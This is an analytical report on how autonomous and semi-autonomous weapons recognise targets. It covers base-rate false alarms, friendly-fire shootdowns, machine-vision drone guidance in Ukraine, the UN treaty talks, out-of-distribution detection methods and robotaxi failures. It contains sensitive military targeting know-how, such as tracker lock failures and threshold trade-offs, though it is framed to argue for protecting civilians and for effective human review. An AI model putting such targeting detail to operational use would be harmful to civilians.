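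Radio emissions can be more informative. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals, and an air-defence radar is a military object however it is used. But the signal gives no information about the people near the radar.

### From image to strike

Suppose a loitering munition circles over a country road looking for military lorries. Its camera is 500 metres from the road, with a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide. At that distance the image covers about 577 metres from side to side, so each pixel covers 0.9 metres. A car seen from the side is five pixels long, and a person is less than one pixel wide. The software may detect movement without enough detail to identify what is moving.

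A lens with a 6-degree view makes the car about 55 pixels long and the person six pixels wide. But the picture is then only 52 metres across, so it no longer shows a playground 100 metres down the road. A view narrow enough to give the detail needed for distinction can therefore be too narrow for judging proportionality. A second camera would help, but it would add weight and require more computing power.

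The software then classifies the object by giving each label on its list a score, such as 0.95 for "military lorry" and 0.04 for "civilian lorry". The scores add up to 1, like probabilities, but labels that score 0.95 are not necessarily right 95 per cent of the time. Engineers have to measure how often they are right, and that rate can change in new surroundings.

If the top score exceeds a threshold that people set in advance, the software treats the object as a target. It then tracks the object by searching each new frame for the patch that best matches the one from the previous frame. When two lorries pass each other, the tracker can jump from one to the other, and the label "military" then moves to a vehicle the classifier never scored.

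In its final dive, a munition travelling at 50 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover a kilometre. A cyclist riding at a typical 5 metres a second covers 100 metres in that time. A weapon that stops checking for civilians once it has locked on will therefore fail to detect people who were out of view at that moment and enter the target area during the dive.

### One military vehicle in 200

Even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose that out of 20,000 vehicles on the road, 100 are military and 19,900 are civilian. The classifier detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian ones for military. It therefore flags 95 military vehicles and 398 civilian ones, so only about 19 per cent of its 493 alarms are right.

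The general formula is:

Share of alarms that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of vehicles that are military, s is the share of military vehicles the system detects, and f is the share of civilian vehicles it misreads as military. With p = 0.005, s = 0.95 and f = 0.02, the result is 0.00475 / 0.02465, or about 0.19.

A munition with one warhead that dives on the first vehicle it flags will hit a civilian vehicle about four times out of five. It flags roughly one vehicle in 41, so on a busy road it may attack soon after it starts searching.

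Programmers can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, but the weapon then misses more military vehicles. The size of this trade-off depends on how much the scores of military and civilian vehicles overlap. The next table assumes that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to reproduce the figures above.

| Military vehicles detected, out of 100 | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles flagged, out of 19,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
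|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | about 1,690 | 6% |
| 95 | 5 | 398 | 19% |
| 80 | 20 | about 43 | 65% |
| 50 | 50 | about 2 | 96% |

The last row is the least trustworthy, though it would reassure many commanders. It depends on the extreme end of the bell curve, where almost no civilian vehicle scores high. Real mistakes tend to cluster. If the local dairy runs green lorries with canvas covers, they may all score as high as army lorries, and raising the threshold will not exclude them.

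Taking a second look has a similar limit. If the errors in two pictures were independent, requiring both to exceed the threshold would cut the 398 false alarms to about 8. But two pictures of the same lorry from the same angle usually produce the same error. A human reviewer brings different knowledge, which makes the errors less alike. If reviewers approved every correct alarm and rejected nine out of ten false ones, about 40 attacks would still be on civilian vehicles, and about 70 per cent of all attacks would be on military ones.

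The share of alarms that are correct depends as much on the mix of traffic as on the software. On a stretch of front line where half the vehicles are military, 98 per cent of the original system's alarms are correct. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully report the same figure from a range with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, even though four out of five of the weapon's alarms will be wrong on an ordinary road.

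### Air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft

Air-defence crews have faced this problem for decades, because most of the aircraft on their screens are harmless. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner was flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all 290 people on board were killed. Members of the crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them.

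The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and sending a civil transponder code. The Navy's investigators concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, misread the data to fit that expectation. Some later analysts also point to the interface, because Aegis had reassigned the airliner's original track number to another aircraft, which was descending. The crew identified the aircraft and the captain authorised the missiles, so this was not a failure of autonomous targeting, but it shows that human approval is a weak safeguard when the person has minutes to decide and already believes the target is hostile.

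Automation played a larger part in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Patriot is an American ground-based air defence system that can classify incoming objects and, in one of its modes, fire at them unless an operator intervenes. In March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed.

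On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. According to the 2018 book *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, a commander ordered the launchers to be ready without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched at once. In this account, a software failure caused the misclassification, and the commander's misunderstanding of what the order would do contributed to the launch.

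A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, explained in 2005 why such accidents were likely. Coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights past as many as 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in 100,000 produces ten mistakes in a million opportunities.

On 22 December 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser that also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody suffered a major injury. The Navy's investigation, summarised in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), found three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across its carrier strike group. Forceful backup means that crew members speak up when they think a decision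 is wrong. The summary does not mention the degree of automation, so the case is evidence about how people check each other but not about software.

### Machine-vision guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, much smaller computers now do part of this work. Many drones switch to AI control for the last 500 metres. The pilot usually puts a box around a target on the video screen, and the drone follows the contents of the box even if jamming, which is often strongest close to the target, cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation can raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

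That figure measures how often a drone reaches the target its pilot chose, whether or not the pilot chose correctly, so a drone that hits a van its pilot wrongly chose counts as a success. This matters in Ukraine because soldiers on both sides often drive ordinary cars, vans and pickups.

A drone can lose its lock when a tree, dust or smoke hides the target. The tracker may then fix on whatever part of the background looks most like the target. It can also switch to a second vehicle of the same colour that passes the first. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If its video link has failed, the pilot cannot detect a wrong lock or call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up. It would be sensible to program the drone to abandon the attack after losing its lock, but it would then have to come down somewhere with a live warhead.

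Neither army publishes how many times its weapons have lost their lock on a target or locked onto the wrong object, and both release videos mainly of hits. The rate of these errors is therefore unknown, as is the number that have harmed civilians.

Some drones may also choose their own targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists two deployed drones, Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout, among AI-enabled weapons, and describes the Lancet as reportedly capable of autonomous targeting. Ukraine's military intelligence service claimed in June 2025 that another Russian drone, the V2U, can search for and select targets by itself. Investigators can establish from a wreck that a drone carried a powerful computer and a camera, which shows what it could do. To prove that it selected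 a target without a person, they would need its logs or software settings.

### Careful machines and frightened soldiers

Some roboticists argue that machines could eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued this in a 2015 article that opposed an early ban. Soldiers shoot too soon because they fear for their lives, and some commit crimes out of anger or revenge. A machine has no life to protect, so its owners can program it to wait, move closer or let an enemy shoot first. It can also record everything it does, which makes abuses harder to hide.

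Arkin's best evidence is a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and those who reported high levels of anger were more likely to do so. The true figure may be higher, because respondents had reasons to hide such acts. But the survey didn't examine how machines would behave in the same streets. Arkin's own software for blocking unlawful attacks was a prototype that he tested in simulated scenarios, and he did not claim that the machines of the time were ready.

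Critics reply that telling civilians from targets requires understanding the situation. Anews reports that the UN human rights office doubts machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that no sensor can detect civilian status and that nobody has a definition of "civilian" precise enough to program. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, including by killing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

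Scharre recalls that when he served in Afghanistan, a girl of about five or six walked around his hidden sniper team with some goats, apparently reporting its position by radio. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. He believes the law might have permitted shooting her as a participant in the fighting, but nobody in the team considered it. A machine programmed to attack whenever the law allows might have shot her.

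This is one anecdote, and critics also lack test data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn, in a hypothetical scenario, that a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. The warning is plausible because image classifiers are known to perform worse in unfamiliar surroundings, but this does not show how often a particular weapon would err.

The dispute depends largely on whether software can detect when its own classification is uncertain. Arkin's cautious robot protects a civilian only if its software assigns low confidence to an ambiguous figure and the robot therefore waits. If the software labels a boy with a stick as a gunman with 0.97 confidence, nothing triggers the wait, and the robot's lack of fear does not protect the boy. People make the same mistake, but different soldiers make it at different times, whereas every copy of a program will tend to make it in the same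 circumstances.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures this danger by "damage potential", or how much harm a system can do before a person can correct it. An autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type could be making the same mistake. If an army sent 20 single-use munitions over roads like the one in the base-rate example, about 16 would dive on civilian vehicles.

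Scharre recommends combining software with human judgement where possible, so that each catches some of the other's mistakes. This is the most convincing position on current evidence, although Flight 655 and the Patriot cases show that having a human operator is not enough. The person reviewing the machine's decision needs time, a source of information other than the machine's label, and permission to refuse. To settle whether machines alone could do better, researchers would have to give trained soldiers and a weapon's software the same ambiguous scenes, including surrenders and civilians carrying tools, and compare their errors. Neither side of the debate has published such a test of a fielded weapon.

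### What AI developers said in 2026

In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to permit every lawful use of its technology. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons. He wrote on 26 February that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. But he called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a product.

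OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon days later. The terms it published bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This may rule out few uses, because Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI also pointed to a technical barrier. The agreement covers models running in data centres, which a weapon cut off by jamming cannot reach.

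Amodei's warning is somewhat credible because companies rarely say their own products aren't good enough for a large customer. But he published no target-recognition results with it, so outsiders cannot check how unreliable the models are. The warning is also about large general-purpose models, while a drone's guidance chip normally runs a much smaller program trained to find vehicles. That program may be better or worse than a large model at finding vehicles, and it cannot recognize anything else.

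### Keeping these weapons away from civilians

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes restricting autonomous weapons so that they rarely have to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from targets. Its 2021 position, reprinted as *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022), would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It would limit the rest to certain targets, areas and durations, and to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

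This would largely preserve existing practice. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or excluded and often under supervision. It warns that these constraints are loosening. Scharre, who is less sceptical of the technology, also saw lawful uses in places such as the deep sea, against military vehicles, and within tight limits of time and space.

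In August 2026 the Red Cross asked for two additions to a draft UN text. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow these weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. Earlier drafts had included this second restriction, but negotiators removed it.

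The two kinds of limit solve different problems. Restricting the weapon to objectives that are military by nature deals with the bus, whose status changes while its appearance stays the same. It helps much less with the green dairy lorry, because a classifier can still mistake a civilian lorry for a military one. Keeping the weapon away from civilian traffic deals with the lorry directly, since the false alarms in the base-rate example came from the 19,900 civilian vehicles on the road.

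Military planners object that much of modern war takes place in towns, and that an enemy could protect its tanks by parking them among houses. Defensive systems raise a further difficulty, because a battery that shoots down missiles over a city saves lives by operating among civilians and may have only seconds to act. A reasonable rule would exempt defences against incoming missiles and shells, but in 2003 two Patriot batteries, which are such defences, mistook aircraft for missiles. The exemption would therefore need conditions, such as keeping the automatic mode off while friendly or civil aircraft are nearby and no attack is under way.

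It is also unclear how large an area must be free of civilians, and for how long. If the weapon itself has to check that nobody is there, the rule relies on the same recognition software whose mistakes it is meant to limit. Commanders can avoid this problem by choosing places where civilians are reliably absent, such as a closed minefield or a stretch of deep water away from fishing grounds.

Some governments oppose any new legal standard. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegation says it understands the references to human control in the experts' text to add nothing to the existing law of war and not to require constant direct control. It also opposes using the text as the basis for a binding treaty. The United States has argued in the same forum since 2018 that autonomy can help reduce civilian casualties, for instance by guiding weapons more precisely. Greater precision reduces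 harm around a correctly chosen target but does not protect a civilian vehicle that the software has wrongly selected.

Compliance is also hard to verify. A software update can make a drone stop waiting for approval, and an inspector looking at the hull would find no difference. This weakens every proposed limit, though commanders who want to obey would still know what the rule requires.

### The UN talks after November 2026

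The chair of a group of government experts told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contained elements for a possible agreement but left open whether that agreement would be binding. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, reported that by August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and two other groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

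At the Geneva conference of 16 to 20 November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations but could not win the required consensus. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia above all for blocking stronger language. Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Although its forces depend heavily on machine-vision guidance, Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026).

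The two-year extension agreed early on 21 November allows the experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It has also pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 states backed in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

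Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States have joined neither of those treaties, and a ban on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way would probably not bind them either.

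## Unfamiliar conditions: why performance falls and why the system may not notice

To operate cautiously, a weapon needs software that reports low confidence at the right moments, mostly when an input is unlike its training data. Methods for flagging such inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection, work fairly well on some unfamiliar objects but no better than chance on others, and it is hard to predict which objects they will work on.

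### What can be unfamiliar

Distribution shift can affect how objects look, which objects are present and how common each one is. Familiar objects can also behave in ways no planner foresaw.

| What changes | At sea | In the air | On land |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a familiar object looks | Fog hides a trawler's masts | A camera looks straight down on aircraft that the training pictures show from the side | Snow covers a lorry's outline |
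| Which objects are present | A floating seaweed farm | A motorised paraglider | A crop sprayer with a folding boom |
| How common each object is | The fishing season fills an empty strait with skiffs | Good weather brings out gliders | Refugees fill a road that carried mainly army lorries |
| How familiar objects behave | Fishing boats gather round a sinking ferry | An airliner with a failed engine turns back against the traffic | A crowd runs towards an explosion to help |

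Bad weather alone can halve a system's accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis software, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Maven proposes targets to people and is not itself a weapon. The figures are more than two years old, but the software is still in service, and a guest on PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* said that American forces were using it in Iran.

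A classifier also learns how common each label is, so its scores become wrong when those proportions change. Suppose half the boats in its training set were patrol craft, and it correctly gives an ambiguous boat a score of 0.9 for "patrol craft". In a strait where only one boat in 200 is a patrol craft, the correct score for the same picture is about 0.04. Engineers can easily correct the scores if they know the new proportions, but they may not know them in wartime.

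Unfamiliar behaviour is the hardest to cover because every object in the scene may be familiar. In 2023 the US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone after a Russian jet dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, points out in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that the drone had no rules for protecting itself and that time delays kept its remote crew from stepping in. People also misread behaviour. In April 1999 NATO pilots mistook a column of refugees near Gjakova in Kosovo for a military convoy and bombed it, killing about 70.

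These changes usually occur together. A boat that moves from a Norwegian test range to the Gulf of Oman encounters different light, hulls, traffic and habits at once, so engineers may struggle to tell which one caused a failure.

### Why a wrong label can get a high score

A typical classifier first computes a raw score z for each label on its list and then converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 with a formula called softmax:

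Score for label i = e^(z of label i) / (sum of e^z over all labels)

Suppose an armed boat's classifier can label objects only as "buoy", "trawler" or "patrol craft", and its camera picks up a grey pilot boat, which ferries harbour pilots out to ships. The raw scores are 1 for "buoy", 2 for "trawler" and 6 for "patrol craft", because the vessel has a grey hull and several aerials. Softmax converts the 6 into a probability of 403 / 414, or about 0.98.

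That number measures only how well "patrol craft" fits compared with the other two labels, so it can be high even when none of the three fits well. The three scores must add up to 1, so they cannot all be low. A less familiar object can score even higher. If it has the same features but exaggerated, and the raw scores double to 2, 4 and 12, the top score rises to 0.9996. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a widely used type of neural network gives scores approaching 1 to almost any input that lies far enough from its training data.

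Engineers can partly correct overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant before converting them, a method called temperature scaling. A constant of 2 would lower the pilot boat's score from 0.98 to 0.82. But engineers choose the constant using familiar pictures, so the corrected scores may match the error rate in familiar conditions and still be wrong in unfamiliar ones. Adding an "other" label also helps, but only with objects that resemble the training examples of "other".

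Blur, spray and distance make a picture ambiguous, and more training will not restore the missing detail. Cummings' 2025 paper distinguishes this uncertainty from the kind that comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. A classifier's confidence score often falls when the picture is blurred, but it may stay high when the picture is sharp and the object is unfamiliar. An operator who has seen low scores in fog may therefore wrongly expect a low score for a pilot boat when the training data included no such boats.

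### The Air Force's confidently wrong tool

The best-known military example dates from 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program to the news site Defense One. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, engineers first fed the program data from a sensor used to look for a single missile at a slanting angle, then data from another sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its own confidence was 90 per cent.

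The 90 per cent figure was the program's estimate of its own accuracy, though retellings sometimes describe it as the accuracy the tool had achieved before the change. An officer who relied on it would have expected about 10 errors in 100 identifications and got about 75.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. His account is a spoken summary with no sample size, and the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it does not show which change caused the drop in accuracy. The tool was also a prototype, and models have improved in the five years since. The case is still useful as an example of accuracy falling sharply while confidence stayed high.

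A sales demonstration in October 2020 had a similar flaw. An executive of a military sensor company presented software that he said could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, but the video marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes the demonstration in its coverage of a report by the UN's disarmament research institute. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the report, was more concerned about errors that never appear in testing. If soldiers know that a system confuses trees with people, they can watch for that error, but they have no reason to suspect that an infrared sensor will mistake a cluster of radiators for a group of people.

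### How software can flag unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection adds a novelty score to the label. The score should be high for unfamiliar inputs. *Open Horizons* (2025) states the usual rule, which is that the software uses its best label if the novelty score is at or below a threshold and outputs "unknown" otherwise. A weapon could then break off or refer the decision to its operator. The simplest novelty score, 1 minus the highest softmax score, fails on the pilot boat for the reasons above.

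Distance methods use the numbers that the network computes internally before it assigns a label. Suppose there are two such numbers. In the training pictures, trawlers cluster around (2, 1) and patrol craft around (8, 1), and few members of either group lie more than 3 units from their group's centre. The pilot boat comes out at (7, 6). It is nearer to the patrol craft than to the trawlers, so the classifier labels it a patrol craft. But it is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1 units, from the centre of that group, so a threshold of 3 would flag it as unfamiliar. The method fails when the network gives a new object nearly the same internal numbers as a familiar one.

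Energy methods use the size of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

Energy = −log(sum of e^z over all labels)

Raw scores of 1, 2 and 6 give the same softmax result as raw scores of −4, −3 and 1, with 0.98 for the top label, but the first set has an energy of about −6.0 and the second about −1.0. If familiar objects normally have energies below −5, the software can flag the second input. It would miss the exaggerated object with raw scores of 2, 4 and 12, because its energy of −12 makes it look more familiar than usual.

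Ensemble methods train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. If five networks give the pilot boat scores of 0.95, 0.20, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.60 for "patrol craft", the spread is a warning. When Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared several methods on increasingly distorted images in 2019, ensembles performed best, although they also got worse. Five networks need about five times the computing power of one, which is hard to fit into a small munition. Because they are trained on the same pictures, they can also all make the same mistake. Monte Carlo dropout, a less demanding substitute, runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

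Engineers can also train the software on images with unfamiliar objects added. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes pasting animals and household objects from other photographs into street scenes. This teaches a system to flag things that look pasted into a street, which may or may not help it flag a crop sprayer in a field. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that the range of things that might appear is enormous. No training set can cover all of it.

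Nearly all of these methods assess one image at a time. *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) criticises them for ignoring how an agent's next view depends on where it has been and what it does. This makes them poorly suited to detecting novel behaviour, since every frame of a crowd running towards an explosion, for example, may look like an ordinary crowd.

### A detector that accepts 95 per cent of familiar scenes

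Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then measure how many novel inputs it wrongly accepts. Some papers instead set it to catch 95 per cent of novel inputs and count false alarms on familiar ones, so a "95 per cent" threshold can refer to either test. Suppose a detector on a loitering munition, set the first way, wrongly accepts 30 per cent of novel scenes. Out of 1,000 novel scenes, it flags 700, and the munition acts on the other 300 as if they were familiar. The detector also flags 50 out of every 1,000 familiar scenes. Because most scenes on a normal mission are familiar, most of its warnings will be false, as with the rare military vehicles discussed earlier.

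The next table shows how moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Familiar scenes flagged, out of 1,000 | Novel scenes accepted, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 560 |
| 50 | 300 |
| 200 | about 90 |
| 300 | 50 |
| about 560 | 10 |

The munition would have to abandon more than half of its ordinary scenes to accept only 10 novel scenes in 1,000. Few commanders would tolerate that, so there will be pressure to set the threshold near the top of the table.

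An accepted scene does not always lead to an attack, because the classifier may then label the object as civilian. But a circling munition photographs the same object many times. If it needed only one accepted picture, and the errors in ten pictures were independent, its chance of accepting a novel object at least once would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. Errors in pictures of the same object are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but designers should still require several acceptances in a row.

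The other common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing and 100 per cent is perfect. On the bell-curve assumption, the detector in the table has an AUROC of about 94 per cent, so a high AUROC can accompany 300 errors in 1,000.

Both measures work only if the software has found the object. An object detector that does not draw a box around a skiff never computes a novelty score for it. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) therefore counts overlooked objects separately from those the software mistakes for something familiar.

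### Results on ships seen by radar

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested six large pretrained models on satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They left each model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. They used two sets of images, one showing details down to about 1.5 metres and the other only to about 20 metres.

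One model trained on the coarse images and tested on the sharp ones was right 64.5 per cent of the time. About 64 per cent of the ships in the test set were cargo ships, and the model reached this score by calling almost everything a cargo ship. It identified none of the tankers or fishing vessels. Mistaking a fishing vessel for a cargo ship would not make the vessel a target, but the error could cause a collision, since a vessel engaged in fishing has right of way over an ordinary power-driven one.

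The team also left one type of ship out of training and tested whether novelty scores would flag it. Each figure below is the AUROC in per cent for the best of the six models, so a navy that had to choose one model beforehand would probably do worse.

| Type of ship left out | Images | Low confidence | Distance to nearest known type | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | Sharp | 63 | 60 | 52 |
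| Fishing | Sharp | 42 | 66 | 49 |
| Tanker | Sharp | 43 | 88 | 50 |
| Cargo | Coarse | 46 | 58 | 50 |
| Fishing | Coarse | 75 | 83 | 52 |
| Tanker | Coarse | 58 | 48 | 52 |

The distance method had an AUROC of 88 per cent on unknown tankers in one set of images and 48 per cent in the other. If the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ships, and the same bell-curve assumption holds, a detector with an AUROC of 88 per cent would accept about half of the unknown ships, and one with an AUROC of 58 per cent would accept more than nine out of ten. The figures below 50 per cent mean that the classifier was generally more confident about ships it had never seen than about those it knew.

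Monte Carlo dropout did no better than guessing, but the test put it at a disadvantage because Awais and colleagues could switch off parts of only the small classifier, not the large model underneath. They did not test energy scores or full ensembles. They also found that distance scores were the best at flagging unknown ships but of little use for catching mistakes among known types. A weapon would therefore need one check for unfamiliar objects and another for uncertainty about which known type an object is.

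### Self-driving cars as the largest public record

Armed forces rarely publish their systems' mistakes, but American regulators require companies to report self-driving car crashes. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, uses these reports to predict how weapons might fail. She attributes half of the self-driving crashes in California in 2023 to possible false detections, in which a car braked hard for an obstacle that was not there and was hit from behind. A third followed unexpected actions by other people. Missed objects caused 10 per cent and poor planning 7 per cent. Developers had anticipated only these last two causes, and the other two emerged once the cars were on public roads.

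The false-detection category is inferred, since a car may also brake hard for a good reason. The percentages are shares of crashes, so they do not measure how often the cars crashed. The second category contains a well-documented case of novel behaviour. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The car braked but struck her. It then failed to detect her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. Its motion sensors had registered the impact moments after its camera captured her, but the software did not connect the two facts, which almost any driver would have done.

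The more recent failures involve Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. Some of them show that a car can detect an unusual condition and still respond unsafely. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a creek, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the road safety regulator NHTSA, states that on faster roads Waymo's cars could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. SFist suspects that Waymo had overcorrected an older version that stopped in traffic for small puddles. If so, Waymo faced the same trade-off that the threshold table shows.

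Copies of the same software also repeat the same mistake. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones around Phoenix five times on 19 April, and that seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones of a lane closure on 18 May. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

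Engineers can fix the situations they have on record without fixing variations of them. Waymo paused freeway trips, changed its software and resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, but California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November. Repairs also fell short with school buses, which are a common sight on the road. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that some cars still passed stopped buses after a recall in December 2025, and that the regulator opened an investigation.

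Asking a person for help can also fail. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars asked the control centre for guidance at the same time. The staff could not keep up, and cars stalled in the streets. Unfamiliar conditions tend to affect a whole fleet at once, so the requests arrive together.

These failures do not make the cars dangerous on average. Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per million miles was falling. Cummings rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because remote staff assist all of these cars. She is right that the record does not separate the software's performance from the staff's help, but a car with remote help could still be safer than a human driver.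 A system that performs well on average over 170 million miles can still perform badly in a construction zone.

### What carries over to weapons

The vision software in cars and weapons has common origins, so weapons will probably also make false detections, high-confidence mistakes and errors that every copy repeats. A swarm of munitions that lost sight of a familiar landmark could overwhelm its operators, as the taxis overwhelmed theirs.

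Most of the differences between robotaxis and autonomous weapons make unfamiliar conditions harder for the weapons. A taxi has laser sensors, a reliable data link and a detailed map of its city, which a weapon may lack. After the floods, Waymo could tighten its weather limits and update its maps within days, but an army cannot postpone a war until the weather is within its system's limits. Taxis also return to the depot with a recording of what went wrong, whereas a one-way munition destroys any onboard recording when it explodes. Weapons also face an enemy who will disguise lorries as soon as the disguise works, while taxis face no comparable effort to deceive them.

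A self-driving car has to act even when its software is uncertain, because stopping in a traffic lane is a hazard. A weapon, however, can usually hold off attacking without endangering anyone nearby, provided it has somewhere safe to go. A weapon's designers could therefore set a much stricter novelty threshold for attacking than for steering.

Ukrainian manufacturers currently mostly avoid the problem by leaving the final strike decision to an operator. Air Force Times reports that every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times does this. The operator can judge unfamiliar objects only while the video link works.

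### Do larger models solve the problem?

Many AI researchers would object that these failures are limited to small models with narrow training data. Their best early evidence was CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. On a standard set of everyday photographs, CLIP scored 76 per cent, the same as an ordinary classifier trained for that set. On photographs of household objects at odd angles and in odd places, the ordinary classifier's score fell to 33 per cent, while CLIP's fell only to 72 per cent.

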